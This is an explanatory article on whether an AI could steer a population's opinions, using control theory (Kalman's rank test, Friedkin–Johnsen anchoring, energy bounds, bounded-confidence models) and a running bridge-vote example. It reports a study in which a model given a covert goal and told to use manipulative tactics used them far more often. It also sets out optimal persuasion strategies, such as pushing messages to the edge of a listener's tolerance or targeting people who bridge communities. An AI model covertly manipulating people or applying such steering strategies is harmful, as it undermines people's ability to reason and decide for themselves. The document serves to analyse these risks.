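# When can an AI steer a human population? Controllability, its failures and the evidence

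## What it means to steer a population

AI systems send messages, rank content, set prices and give advice, all of which can change what people believe, want or do. Steering a population means using these effects to bring it to a state chosen in advance. Whether an AI can do that depends on how people respond to the system and to one another, how long their responses last, and what information the system can get about them.

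Most of the vocabulary comes from control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how inputs affect a system that changes over time. It developed around engines and aircraft, but mathematicians now also apply it to opinions. *Speaking of Opinions* (Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent, 2026) reviews models in which the input is an advertisement, a group of leaders, a liar who tells each listener a different story, or a change in who hears whom.

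### A town and a ballot measure

Take a town of 1,000 residents that will vote on a measure to fund a new bridge. Each resident's support is a number from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly for). Four hundred residents ask an AI assistant about the measure, and the other six hundred never use it.

The *population state* is the list of all 1,000 numbers at a given time. An *optimizer* is a system that chooses interventions to raise the score of some objective. An *intervention*, or input, is anything the optimizer can set that may change the state. Here, it is how far the assistant's answers lean toward a yes. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives next week's state from this week's state and intervention, so they must include how residents persuade each other as well as how they react to the assistant. Influence often runs in a loop. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis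 of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) treats content ranking as a feedback-control problem because recommendations change the user, and later recommendations depend on the changed user.

Two quantities do much of the work. *Influence gain* is how far one unit of intervention moves the state at once. *Persistence* is the share of an induced change that remains after a given time without further intervention. Suppose (the numbers are invented, and they ignore talk between neighbours) that a week of slanted answers adds 2 points to the support of each resident who uses the assistant, and that half of any induced change survives to the following week. If $d_t$ is the total shift after $t$ weeks, then

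$$d_{t+1} = 0.5\,d_t + 2.$$

The shift grows from 2 points to 3 to 3.5 in successive weeks and approaches 4, where the weekly loss would equal the weekly gain. Only 400 residents in 1,000 are affected, so the town's average rises by less than 1.6 points. A town that starts at an average of 46 will never reach 50 this way, however long the assistant continues.

If persistence is 0.9 a week and nothing else changes, the town's average can rise by at most 8 points instead of 1.6, and it passes 50 in the seventh week. If the vote is in four weeks, the average will have reached only about 48.8. The *reachable set* contains every population state that the available interventions can produce from a given start within a given time. Here it includes states that average 50 if the campaign lasts seven weeks, but not if it lasts four.

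### Influence, control and averages

A system is *controllable* if unrestricted inputs can move it from any state to any other in finite time. Controllability is much stronger than influence, which requires only that the intervention make some difference. The town as described is not controllable, because nothing the assistant does affects the six hundred residents who don't use it.

Reaching everybody would not be enough either. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) gives a small example in which an input drives one central node, which drives two others. If the nodes are people and the central person always moves one friend twice as far as the other, the two friends' opinions will stay in that ratio from a neutral start. The input can raise both opinions or lower both, but it can't raise one and lower the other unless a second input goes directly to one of the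 friends.

The optimizer can, however, bring the average of the two friends to any value. An average is an *aggregate target*, which summarizes the population rather than specifying each person's state. Interventions that put every resident where the optimizer wants them also produce the right average, but the average can be right without every resident being there, so it is never the harder target. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024), in *Duality between controllability and observability for target control and estimation in networks*, state the general version for linear models. They write the target as $z = Fx$, where $x$ is the state and $F$ is a matrix that defines the quantities to be controlled. For the town's average, $F$ is a single row in which every entry is 1/1,000. The system is "output controllable" if inputs can bring $z$ from zero to any value in finite time, which can be checked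 with an algebraic rank test. They note that controlling the whole state of a large network is often infeasible or unnecessary.

Targeting fewer nodes also takes less *energy*, which in this literature means the square of the input's size added up over time. *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (2016) illustrates this with three nodes driven through one of them. The required energy is lower when only one node has to reach a specified final state than when all three do.

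The aggregate being steered has to be the one that decides the outcome, though. Suppose support for a measure is 45 among 600 residents and 70 among the other 400, and people vote yes only if their support is above 50. Average support is 55, but the measure gets only 40% of the vote. An optimizer that raised the average by making supporters more enthusiastic would reach its target without adding any yes votes, and the measure would still fail.

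### Five conditions

The claim that an AI could steer the town bundles together five separate conditions:

- the intervention has some effect;
- the target lies in the reachable set, given the budget and the time;
- the effect lasts long enough;
- the optimizer knows enough to choose well;
- the optimizer has a reason to steer, meaning that its objective scores higher when the population moves.

People often argue for one of these and conclude all five.

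**Effect.** A campaign can have money, data and a motive and still have no effect if nobody opens the app. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025) point out in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* that route recommendations don't affect a driver who ignores them. They add that, in the standard theory of a road network with a very large number of fully rational drivers, recommendations change no one's route. They doubt this prediction because Google Maps and Waze visibly affect traffic. Effects can also depend on the size of the intervention. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 Reddit users with language models and added AI agents that argued against the majority. Five or twenty agents had no detectable effect, but forty did.

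The opinions a planner can steer a population to depend as much on the kind of intervention as on its strength. Estrada and colleagues prove that a planner with a separate, direct input to each person can bring a population to consensus at any opinion, at least in the limit of long time, though they add that nobody may have the resources to treat people individually. A planner who can change only who hears whom can produce consensus only within the range of existing opinions, because people in these models move toward opinions they encounter. If every resident of the town stands between 20 and 45, no re-ranking of their feeds will bring them to agreement at 50. *Steering opinion dynamics through control of social networks* (2024) similarly shows that for any target short of the two extremes, there are starting opinions and networks from which consensus at the target is impossible.

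Budgets shrink the reachable set further. Paul, Cruz Juarez and colleagues (2026), in *On Online Control of Opinion Dynamics*, model a planner who spends on advertising, discounts or messages, where a unit of spending pulls person $i$ toward the target in proportion to a susceptibility $h_i$. For the spending schedules they analyse, and if the deadline leaves room to spend it all, a total budget $C$ guarantees that nobody ends up further from the target than

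$$(\text{largest initial gap}) \times e^{-C/S}, \qquad S = \sum_i \frac{1}{h_i}.$$

Each halving of the gap therefore takes the same effort, about $0.69\,S$. Stubborn people also greatly increase the sum $S$. A resident with susceptibility 0.001 adds as much to it as 500 residents with susceptibility 0.5, so a planner who needs only a majority may do better to leave him alone.

A state can be reachable for an assistant that has no effect on the population. If the town is drifting toward 50 by itself, a state that averages 50 is in the reachable set even of an assistant that does nothing. This is why a forecast that came true, or a campaign whose side won, is poor evidence of steering.

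**Persistence.** In a 50-round simulation, He et al. withdrew 80 AI agents partway through. When the agents were withdrawn at round 10, the share of simulated users on their side finished about 1 percentage point above the baseline. When they were withdrawn at round 30, it finished 5.5 points above. How long an effect needs to last depends on its purpose. A shift in opinion can decide a vote even if it disappears the next morning, but a public health campaign to get people to exercise for life needs either high persistence or an intervention that never stops. Controllability doesn't guarantee persistence, because a system that inputs can bring to a state may not stay there. A permanent effect can also be small. If an assistant permanently moves one resident from 50 to 100 in a town of 1,000, the town's average rises by only 0.05 points.

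**Knowledge.** A polling firm might predict every resident's reaction perfectly but have no way to reach them. More often, a would-be controller can reach people but doesn't know enough to steer them. According to Liu and Barabási, control usually requires an accurate map of who affects whom, a description of how each part behaves, and the values of the parameters. For most complex systems, at least one of these is missing. Paul and colleagues assume that susceptibility is hidden, since people are bad at judging their own, and their algorithm alternates between estimating it and steering. An estimate from one issue also can't safely be applied to another. In He and colleagues' simulations, the same 80 agents raised the share of users opposing the prevailing view by 33.2 percentage points on capitalism, 12.5 on abortion and 0.5 on feminism.

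In Paul and colleagues' model, however, the planner can reach the target without exact estimates, though more slowly. If every resident responds in the same direction, pushing everyone toward "yes" is a workable plan even for an optimizer that knows almost nothing else.

An assistant might be able to decide the outcome of the bridge vote but have no reason to, because its objective rewards only accurate answers. How an optimizer uses its influence depends on its objective. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, derive a recommender's behaviour from the weights its platform puts on engagement, stable preferences, polarization and diversity between users. With suitable weights the system settles down, but too much weight on engagement can destabilize it, contrary to the designers' aims.

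An AI with a reason to steer people may still fail to do so. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Google DeepMind in which a model was given a covert goal and, in one condition, was also told to use manipulative tactics. In the public policy conversations, this instruction raised the share of responses with such tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but there was no significant difference in how many people changed their beliefs or acted on them. Populations can also change without any objective driving the change. One hypothesis of this kind is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their say bit by bit as institutions hand work to AI.

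### Manipulation and persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts and sound reasons that leaves people free to deliberate, and manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens their capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the line between them is contentious in practice (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The distinction does not affect the mathematics of reachability. If an honest cost estimate and a false scare each move a resident by 2 points, they enter the equations as the same number, unless one wears off faster.

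### What each kind of evidence can settle

A theorem establishes what follows from a model's assumptions. *Opinion Dynamics on Discourse Sheaves* (2020) proves that in a connected network whose members simply average their neighbours' opinions, unlimited influence over one person is enough to bring everyone, eventually, to any chosen opinion. The proof is correct, but it gives a real town little reason to worry, because residents drift back to their own views, nobody has unlimited influence over anyone, and the change may not be complete until well after a vote. Theorems showing that steering is impossible are often more useful, because they identify what an optimizer would have to change, such as adding a channel or increasing its budget, before steering became possible.

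Simulations can model dynamics too complex for proofs and reveal thresholds that nobody wrote into the equations, but they cannot measure a human influence gain. The forty-agent threshold applies to language models playing Reddit users. Whether a real forum has such a threshold, or has one near the same ratio, must be tested separately.

Measuring the gain requires experiments on people. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India to either a conversation with the model or a set of written cards, so the difference between the groups is a causal effect. But they measured the effect right after the conversation, so the study provides little evidence about how long it lasts, and they say that one-to-one conversations only partly address influence on groups or societies. Such an experiment also guarantees exposure, whereas six hundred people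 in the town never open the assistant.

Measurements in deployment include factors that laboratory experiments leave out, such as the cost of getting content in front of people and the presence of rival messages. So far they show less influence than the experiments might suggest. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies' investigations of influence operations found little evidence that people shared the content widely, and that AI-generated items make up only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. These findings don't establish what a determined optimizer could achieve. Low observed influence might mean that the gain is small, that competing messages cancelled it, or that nobody with a large budget has tried. Distinguishing these explanations requires varying the intervention on live users and keeping a comparison group, which usually only the platform can do.

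## Linear models: when inputs can reach every state, and when they cannot

In the bridge campaign, a single equation, $d_{t+1} = 0.5\,d_t + 2$, described everyone who used the assistant, because they all reacted alike and nobody talked to a neighbour. When $n$ people also influence one another, the equation becomes

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t).$$

The population state $x(t)$ is now a column of $n$ opinions, and $u(t)$ is the intervention in week $t$. The entry $a_{ij}$ of the matrix $A$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$'s opinion, and $a_{ii}$, her self-weight, is the weight she gives to her own opinion from the week before. $B$ lists the influence gains. If the optimizer has several separate message streams, $u(t)$ has one entry and $B$ has one column for each stream.

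The model is linear, so doubling a message doubles its effect, and the effects of different messages add up. Real people may resist when someone pushes them too hard, and no fixed matrix can represent that. But linear models allow exact answers, and Liu and Barabási point out that they can also show whether a nonlinear system is controllable near an equilibrium.

### Averaging and anchoring

In the DeGroot model, people average. Each person's next opinion is

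$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t),$$

where the weights $w_{ij}$ are never negative and each person's weights add up to 1. Suppose everyone gives some weight to their own opinion and at least one person influences all the others, directly or through a chain of acquaintances. Then the group always ends in agreement.

Real groups often don't. The Friedkin–Johnsen model accounts for this by adding an anchor, which is the opinion the person started with:

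$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-\lambda_i)\,x_i(0).$$

The person's susceptibility, $\lambda_i$, is a number between 0 and 1. At $\lambda_i = 1$ she averages as in the DeGroot model, and at $\lambda_i = 0$ her opinion never changes.

Unlike most models of opinion, this one has been tested in experiments. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (Ravazzi, Dabbene and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with 30 groups of four people. The groups discussed dilemmas such as how confident one should be of success before choosing a risky investment over a safe one. Participants wrote down their opinions, talked for fifteen minutes and wrote down their opinions again. They then divided a set of chips among the members of the group to show how much each had influenced them. The model's predictions from the chips were close to the opinions people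 recorded. That is decent support for the equation in small groups, though the participants handed out the chips after they knew how the discussion had gone, and the experiment did not test the equation in a population the size of a town.

These models can include an AI as one more speaker, to whom person $i$ gives the weight $b_i$. The examples below put opinions on a scale from −1 (entirely against) to 1 (entirely for). The AI's messages must also lie between −1 and 1, since no message can be more than entirely for or against.

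### Kalman's rank test

Suppose that everyone starts at 0. The first three weeks are then

$$x(1) = B\,u(0)$$
$$x(2) = AB\,u(0) + B\,u(1)$$
$$x(3) = A^2B\,u(0) + AB\,u(1) + B\,u(2).$$

The column $B$ is the immediate effect of a message. $AB$ is its effect a week later, after people have partly forgotten it and passed it on, and $A^2B$ is its effect after two weeks. Every state the optimizer can produce from 0 is a weighted sum of these columns, with the messages as the weights. If the population starts elsewhere, the state also includes the term $A^t x(0)$, which is where the population would have gone without any messages. The optimizer can't change that term, but if it knows $A$ it can calculate it and allow for it.

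Rudolf Kalman's test from the 1960s follows from this. The system is controllable if and only if the matrix

$$\mathcal{C} = [\,B,\; AB,\; A^2B,\; \dots,\; A^{n-1}B\,]$$

has rank $n$, meaning that $n$ of its columns point in independent directions. Mixtures of $n$ independent columns fill the whole $n$-dimensional space of states. With fewer, the mixtures fill only a line, a plane or some larger flat subset, and no message takes the population out of it.

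The list of columns can stop at $A^{n-1}B$. Each block of columns is the previous one multiplied by $A$, so once a further week of delay adds no new direction, no later week will either. There are only $n$ independent directions, so at most the first $n$ blocks can add one.

### Three people and one AI

Person 1 hears the AI, and persons 2 and 3 hear person 1:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2\\ 0\\ 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

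Multiplying out gives

$$\mathcal{C} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.16 & 0.128\\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.13\\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.13\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second and third rows are identical, so the rank is 2 and the system is not controllable. Subtracting person 3's equation from person 2's shows what is out of reach:

$$x_2(t+1) - x_3(t+1) = 0.5\,\big(x_2(t) - x_3(t)\big).$$

The gap between the opinions of persons 2 and 3 halves every week whatever the AI sends. This gap is an *uncontrollable direction*, a combination of the state's numbers that no sequence of inputs can affect. The AI can still affect the average of the three opinions. If all three start at 0, a constant message of 1 raises the average above 0.5 in five weeks.

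An uncontrollable direction is an obstacle only to an optimizer whose goal requires changing it. The gap between persons 2 and 3 closes by itself, which prevents an optimizer from keeping them in disagreement but helps one that is trying to get all three to support the bridge.

Now change the last row of $A$ to (0.4, 0, 0.6), so that person 3 gives a little more weight to her own opinion and a little less to person 1's. The matrix becomes

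$$\mathcal{C} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.16 & 0.128\\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.13\\ 0 & 0.08 & 0.112\end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 3. The system is controllable, because person 3 now reacts more slowly than person 2 and a well-timed series of messages can exploit the difference.

Suppose the optimizer wants to go from 0 to the state (0, 0.1, −0.1) in three weeks, with person 1 neutral and the other two slightly apart. The opinions of persons 2 and 3 require

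$$0.13\,u(0) + 0.1\,u(1) = 0.1, \qquad 0.112\,u(0) + 0.08\,u(1) = -0.1.$$

The only solution is $u(0) = -22.5$ and $u(1) = 30.25$. Returning person 1 to neutral then requires $u(2) = -9.8$. The inputs are large because a message affects persons 2 and 3 in nearly the same way. To leave a small difference between them, the AI has to push both far in one direction and then almost all the way back.

If messages must lie between −1 and 1, the target cannot be reached, however late the deadline, because it needs a gap of 0.2 between persons 2 and 3. From a neutral start, the widest possible gap comes from arguing against the measure for a long time and then switching to full support. Person 2 comes round sooner than person 3, and five weeks after the switch she is ahead by about 0.105. A system can therefore pass Kalman's test even when the messages that actually exist cannot bring it to a state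 that looks modest, because the definition of controllability allows unrestricted inputs.

### Four ways to fail the test

Controllability fails most simply when the AI's input has no effect. If nobody gives the AI any weight, $B$ is zero, so $\mathcal{C}$ is also zero, and the only reachable state at any date is the one the population would have reached without the AI's input.

The test also fails if no path of influence leads from the AI to some person, because that person's row is zero in every column. Indirect paths count, so the six hundred residents who never open the assistant are out of reach only if they also pay no attention to the four hundred who do. *Graph Distances and Controllability of Networks* (Yazıcıoğlu, Abbas and Egerstedt, 2016) shows that distance also matters in networks whose members move toward their neighbours. If someone is $d$ links away from the person who gets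 the input, her row is zero in the first $d$ columns and nonzero in the next. With a single input, the rank is therefore at least one more than the distance to the furthest person, whatever the weights, so a line of people with the input at one end always passes the test, however long it is.

Interchangeable people are a less obvious problem, because the AI may reach all of them. Persons 2 and 3 in the first example listen to the same source and have the same self-weight, so every message moves them equally. Liu and Barabási give a second test, equivalent to Kalman's, that picks out such cases. A system is uncontrollable exactly when there is a nonzero row of numbers $v$ with

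$$vA = \mu v \quad\text{and}\quad vB = 0$$

for some number $\mu$. The combination $vx$ then only gets multiplied by $\mu$ each week, and no input enters it. In the example $v = (0, 1, -1)$ and $\mu = 0.5$.

This can also happen with people who aren't exact twins. If person 3's row were (0.4, 0, 0.5), with the missing 0.1 going to a fixed neutral source, she would respond to every message exactly 0.8 times as much as person 2, and the rank would still be 2. Control fails here because they have the same self-weight and so react at the same speed. If everyone in a group of $N$ gives everyone the same weight, full control takes $N-1$ separate inputs, so a committee of ten would need nine.

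Symmetry can also make controllability depend on the size of the network in ways that are hard to guess. Yazıcıoğlu and colleagues cite a result about people standing in a line with equal links: a single input works from every position if and only if the number of people is a power of two. With four people, the input can go to any of them, but with three it fails if it goes to the person in the middle, because the two at the ends are interchangeable.

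Fully anchored people ($\lambda_i = 0$) don't respond to messages, even if they read every one, so their rows are zero, just as if no path reached them. They also cut off anyone connected to the AI only through them. A partially anchored resident with a susceptibility of 0.01 barely moves but still counts as responsive in Kalman's test, which only distinguishes zero from nonzero.

### A test for averages and other aggregates

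For aggregate targets $z = Fx$, where each row of $F$ defines one aggregate, a start at 0 gives

$$z(t) = FB\,u(t-1) + FAB\,u(t-2) + FA^2B\,u(t-3) + \cdots,$$

so the same reasoning as before applies to shorter columns. Unrestricted inputs can bring the aggregates to any values if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,FB,\; FAB,\; \dots,\; FA^{n-1}B\,] = \text{the number of rows of } F.$$

A single aggregate is controllable if at least one entry is nonzero. In the first three-person example, the average has $F = (\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ and entries of about 0.067, 0.12 and 0.129, so it is controllable. The gap has $F = (0, 1, -1)$ and is not controllable, because its entries are all zero. Controlling both the average and the gap would require rank 2, but the rank here is 1.

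In models where people only ever move toward what they hear, no entry in $A$ or $B$ is negative, so a message's effects on different people can't cancel out in an average. The test for the average therefore succeeds if even one person gives the AI any weight. Showing that a population is uncontrollable thus gives little reassurance about outcomes that depend on an average. However, when messages are confined to [−1, 1], the average may move very little. The test does not cover vote shares, which count the people past a threshold and so don't have the form $Fx$.

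### What anchoring does to a campaign

Adding an AI's push to the Friedkin–Johnsen model gives

$$x(t+1) = \Lambda W x(t) + (I-\Lambda)\,x(0) + B\,u(t),$$

where $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of susceptibilities, $W$ the matrix of weights and $I$ the identity matrix. Here $u = 0$ means that the AI is silent. If the AI repeats the same message $u$ for long enough, opinions settle at

$$x^* = (I - \Lambda W)^{-1}\big[(I-\Lambda)\,x(0) + B\,u\big].$$

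The first term in the brackets gives the equilibrium without the AI, so the campaign has shifted the equilibrium by $(I-\Lambda W)^{-1}B\,u$. After the AI stops, the shift $d$ follows $d(t+1) = \Lambda W\,d(t)$.

Suppose person 1's opinion each week is half her opinion from the week before plus half her anchor, and the AI's message adds $0.2\,u$. Persons 2 and 3 each put a weight of 0.4 on person 1's opinion from the week before, 0.4 on their own and 0.2 on their anchors. All three anchors are at 0. A constant message of 1 eventually raises person 1 to 0.4 and the others to about 0.27. The average levels off at 0.31, however long the campaign lasts. After it ends, the average falls to 0.24, 0.16 and 0.09 in the next three weeks and is below 0.03 after five. Persons 2 and 3 don't move in the first week because they are still responding to person 1's opinion from the last week of the campaign.

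Without anchors, the same AI can steer people far more effectively. In the first three-person example, a constant message of 1 brings all three people's opinions arbitrarily close to 1. If the AI then goes silent, which is different from sending a neutral message, person 1 has only her own opinion to go on, so she keeps it. The other two stay with her, and the shift is permanent.

According to Ravazzi and colleagues, opinions return to the old equilibrium if everyone is either at least partly anchored or influenced, directly or through others, by someone who is. A group of unanchored people who listen only to each other would keep whatever opinion the AI had left them with.

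The condition is weak, but the return can be extremely slow. In a hypothetical town of 1,000, everyone adopts the town's average opinion each week except one resident, who never changes her mind. If a campaign has moved all the others equally, its effect fades by a thousandth a week, and half of it remains after 13 years. If instead every resident has a susceptibility of 0.9, half of the effect is gone in seven weeks. The shift fades in both towns, but only in the second does it fade fast enough to be reassuring. Finding out which town real populations resemble requires experiments that follow up with people weeks later.

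Tian and Wang (2016), in *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents*, rewrite the Friedkin–Johnsen model in a way that makes the fading easy to understand. They treat each person's initial opinion as an additional member of the network, a leader whose opinion never changes. A town of 1,000 anchored residents becomes a network of 1,000 residents and 1,000 leaders, and no input affects the leaders. The AI can shift the residents' opinions, but when it stops, the leaders draw them back.

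The same paper also relaxes the assumption that anchors are fixed. When related issues come up one after another, a person's starting opinion on the next issue depends partly on her starting opinion on the last one and partly on what other people think. Tian and Wang prove that a group with anchored members can then reach agreement over a series of issues, although it would not on any single issue. Their model has no outside optimizer. But if anchors shift from one issue to the next, a campaign on the bridge might also affect opinions about the next bridge, which a model with fixed anchors would not capture.

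Having a separate input for every person doesn't make a shift in opinion last. In Mariano and Frasca's model, the recommender has its own input for each user on each topic, so it passes Kalman's controllability test immediately. But if the recommendations stop, opinions return to a baseline that depends on users' inner beliefs and their neighbours.

### Controllability without knowing the weights

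Kalman's test requires every entry of $A$, and nobody has those numbers for a real town. C.-T. Lin's 1974 alternative, which Liu and Barabási review, needs only a map of who influences whom. Each entry of $A$ and $B$ is either fixed at zero, because there is no link, or free to take any value. The system is *structurally controllable* if some choice of the free values passes Kalman's test. If one choice passes, almost every choice does, and a tiny change in one weight removes any exception.

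Lin proved that only two things can prevent structural controllability. One is a person whom no path from an input reaches. The other is a *dilation*, a set of people that together has fewer sources of influence than members. Persons 2 and 3 would form a dilation if they had no self-weights, because person 1 would be their only source. With self-weights, each is also a source for herself, so there is no dilation. The three-person system is therefore structurally controllable, and setting both self-weights to 0.5 is one of the rare choices of weights that make it uncontrollable. How often this exception arises in practice depends on the modeller, because giving all residents the same self-weight, for want of better data, produces it.

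In 2011 Liu, Slotine and Barabási used Lin's theorem to count the separate inputs a network needs. Their method finds the largest set of links in which no two start at the same person or end at the same person. The person at the start of each chosen link can steer the person at its end, and has no one else to steer. Anyone who is not at the end of a chosen link needs a separate input. If the set has $M$ links, a network of $N$ people therefore needs $N - M$ inputs, or one input if $M = N$.

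By this count, a celebrity with $N-1$ followers who have no other connections gives the optimizer little control. She can steer only one of them independently, so the optimizer needs $N-1$ inputs. More generally, *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) lists among the 2011 study's main results that the people who need their own inputs tend not to be the hubs, and that dense networks with evenly spread connections need few inputs. But for someone who wants to raise the average, the celebrity may be the best person to persuade, since one message to her moves all her followers the same way.

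Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012), in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks*, accepted the mathematics of these counts but objected to an assumption behind them. Unless the data list a link from a node to itself, the method assumes that the node's state stays constant when nothing acts on it. But most real things change on their own. Neurons return to their resting activity, molecules decay, and (to add the case that matters here) opinions drift back toward anchors. The equations represent such a tendency as a link from the node to itself. Once every node has such a link, every node can be its own source, so none is left over and the count falls to one input for any network.

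Cowan and colleagues argued that a method is a bad guide to real networks if its answer can change from "most of the nodes" to "one" depending on how the modeller treats each node's own behaviour. They did not believe that one input could control a power grid or a food web in practice. The single input also has to go to more than one node. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) notes that in the 2011 construction one signal would have to go to every node, and Cowan and colleagues show that it can go to a smaller set, as long as all the other nodes are downstream of that set.

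Liu and Barabási replied that the drop to one input depends on the self-weights being independent of each other. If all nodes have the same self-weight, the number of inputs needed is the same as if they had none. If there are several kinds of node, the number is lowest when the kinds are equally common. A town where everyone is equally stubborn therefore takes many inputs to control, more than a town with a mix of stubborn and suggestible residents.

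Real people's self-weights surely all differ at least slightly, which favours the answer that one input is enough. But slight differences are almost useless to an optimizer because the messages must be very large, which a count of inputs doesn't show. In the three-person example, self-weights of 0.5 and 0.6 required messages of up to 30 times the permitted size. If person 3's row were (0.49, 0, 0.51), the system would still be controllable, but the first two messages would have to be about −202 and 264.

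Two other results give reason to be wary of network maps that omit the weights of the links. Gates and Rocha (2016), in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, compared structure-only methods with models of gene regulation whose full dynamics they could compute, and found that the methods sometimes gave too few control points and sometimes too many. Abbas, Shabbir and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-off Between Controllability and Robustness in Diffusively Coupled Networks*, required the network to be controllable for every choice of nonzero weights, which is stricter than requiring it for almost every choice. Under that requirement, the networks that best withstand noise and lost links, which are chains of tightly knit cliques, need many inputs. Dense networks can thus look easy or hard to control, depending on whether one ignores the exceptional weights for which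 control fails.

### How large the inputs must be

Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, argue that the energy of the inputs, the sum of their squares, is a better measure of controllability than a yes or no. They collect the effects of all past inputs in a matrix called the controllability Gramian,

$$G_T = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} A^k B B^{\top} (A^{\top})^k.$$

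The least energy that takes the population from 0 to a state $x_f$ in $T$ weeks is $x_f^{\top} G_T^{-1} x_f$. If $G_T$ has a very small eigenvalue, the optimizer's inputs have almost no effect in some direction, and moving the population that way takes a lot of energy. In the three-person example with self-weights of 0.5 and 0.6, going from 0 to the state (0, 0.1, −0.1) in three weeks takes an energy of about 1,517. By comparison, five messages of size 1, with a total energy of 5, are enough to raise the average past 0.5.

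Their simplest case is a line of people in which the first gets the input and each other person adopts half of the previous person's opinion. Like every such line, it passes Kalman's test. But the input's effect halves with each person after the first, so moving the tenth person by one unit requires an input of 512. The energy needed to move the last person in a line of $n$ by one unit is $4^{n-1}$, which is 262,144 for ten people. If the input can't exceed 1, the tenth person never moves by more than 0.002.

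Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that this is typical of a broad class of networks. Suppose that influence between any two people is equal in both directions and that disturbances die out, with the most persistent pattern shrinking by a factor $\rho$ each week. If $m$ of the $n$ people get their own inputs, the energy needed for the hardest target of size one (the squared changes add up to 1) is at least

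$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{\rho^{\,2(\lceil n/m\rceil - 1)}},$$

where $\lceil n/m\rceil$ is $n/m$ rounded up. For a town of 1,000 with $\rho = 0.9$ and ten people getting separate messages, this comes to about 218 million. Ten streams of messages between −1 and 1 can spend at most 10 a week, so the campaign would take more than 400,000 years, even if each message moved its recipient one for one. With separate messages for 400 residents, the bound drops to 0.29 and no longer rules anything out. In general, keeping the energy bounded as a network of this class grows requires inputs to a fixed share of its members.

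This bound is the best theoretical reason to doubt that an AI could arrange the opinions of a whole society through a few influential people. It is a much weaker reason to doubt what an assistant with millions of users could do, because the assistant already has a separate channel to a large share of the population. The bound also concerns the hardest target, and an optimizer could choose an easier one. Real influence is often one-sided, which may weaken the bound, although the paper gives a one-sided example in which the number of inputs must still grow with the network.

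A network can be easier to steer if it is made up of communities. Pasqualetti and colleagues describe a strategy that divides the network into clusters and gives inputs to everyone linked to another cluster. Those inputs cancel the influence of other clusters, so the optimizer can steer each cluster as if it were isolated. The energy required then depends on the clusters and how strongly they affect one another, and need not grow with the size of the whole network. In a population of loosely connected communities, the people who connect them could be more useful to an optimizer than the people with the largest followings.

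Keeping the population in a chosen state can take more inputs than getting it there. As Cowan and colleagues point out, holding several quantities at chosen values takes at least as many independent inputs as there are quantities. Even if the AI could send its impossible messages and bring the three people to (0, 0.1, −0.1), a week later persons 2 and 3 would be at 0.05 and −0.06, whatever it sent next. A steady message can hold the three people only in states where they all agree. An optimizer with a single broadcast can therefore hold one aggregate steady, such as the town's average. It needs a second message stream to keep two neighbourhoods at different chosen levels.

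## Resistance, thresholds and rival influencers

In a linear model, a message moves a listener further the more it differs from her opinion. If her opinion is 0 and she gives an AI a weight of 0.2, a message of 0.3 moves her by 0.06 and a message of 0.9 moves her by 0.18. An optimizer built to raise her opinion should therefore always send the most extreme message it can.

*Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023) cites empirical studies in which people were more receptive to a message the closer it was to their existing attitude. If distant messages lose most of their effect, linear models overstate how far an optimizer can shift opinion, and the error is largest for the strongest pushes.

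### Listeners who ignore distant opinions

In bounded-confidence models, people ignore opinions that are too far from their own. *Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014) presents one such model alongside the DeGroot model. In this standard version, each person has a confidence radius, and her next opinion is the average of all opinions within that radius, including her own. This is still weighted averaging, but the weights depend on everyone's current opinions, and a tiny change in one opinion can reduce a weight to zero.

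Suppose the listener at 0 has a radius of 0.3 and still gives a weight of 0.2 to any message within it. A message of 0.9 then has no effect, however often the AI repeats it. But if the AI keeps its message 0.3 above her current opinion, she moves by 0.06 a week. After ten weeks she is at 0.6, close enough for a message of 0.9 to influence her.

Glendinning, Gomes and Wolfram (2025), in *What is the optimal way to lie?*, find the same contrast for a liar who can present a different opinion to each member of a group. If a listener's openness doesn't depend on how far the stated opinion is from their own, the liar generally does best to exaggerate as much as possible until the listener is near the goal, and then to state the goal itself. If each listener ignores opinions beyond a certain distance, the liar has to stay at the edge of that range. *Optimal control in opinion dynamics models* (2022)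 likewise suggests that a persuader facing such listeners should tone the arguments down. In one of its scenarios, where influence declines gradually with distance instead of cutting off, a message one position away from the listener's produces an expected shift of 0.1, and a message four positions away produces 0.057. In a linear model, the second shift would be four times the first.

Discounting can also give an optimizer control it would otherwise lack. In a linear model, the choice of broadcast (the same message for everyone) has no effect on the gap between two residents who respond identically. Suppose they start at 0 and 0.8, with the radius and weight as before. In the linear model, the gap shrinks to 0.64 after one message, whatever the message is. With a cut-off, a broadcast of 1 moves only the second resident, and the gap grows to 0.84.

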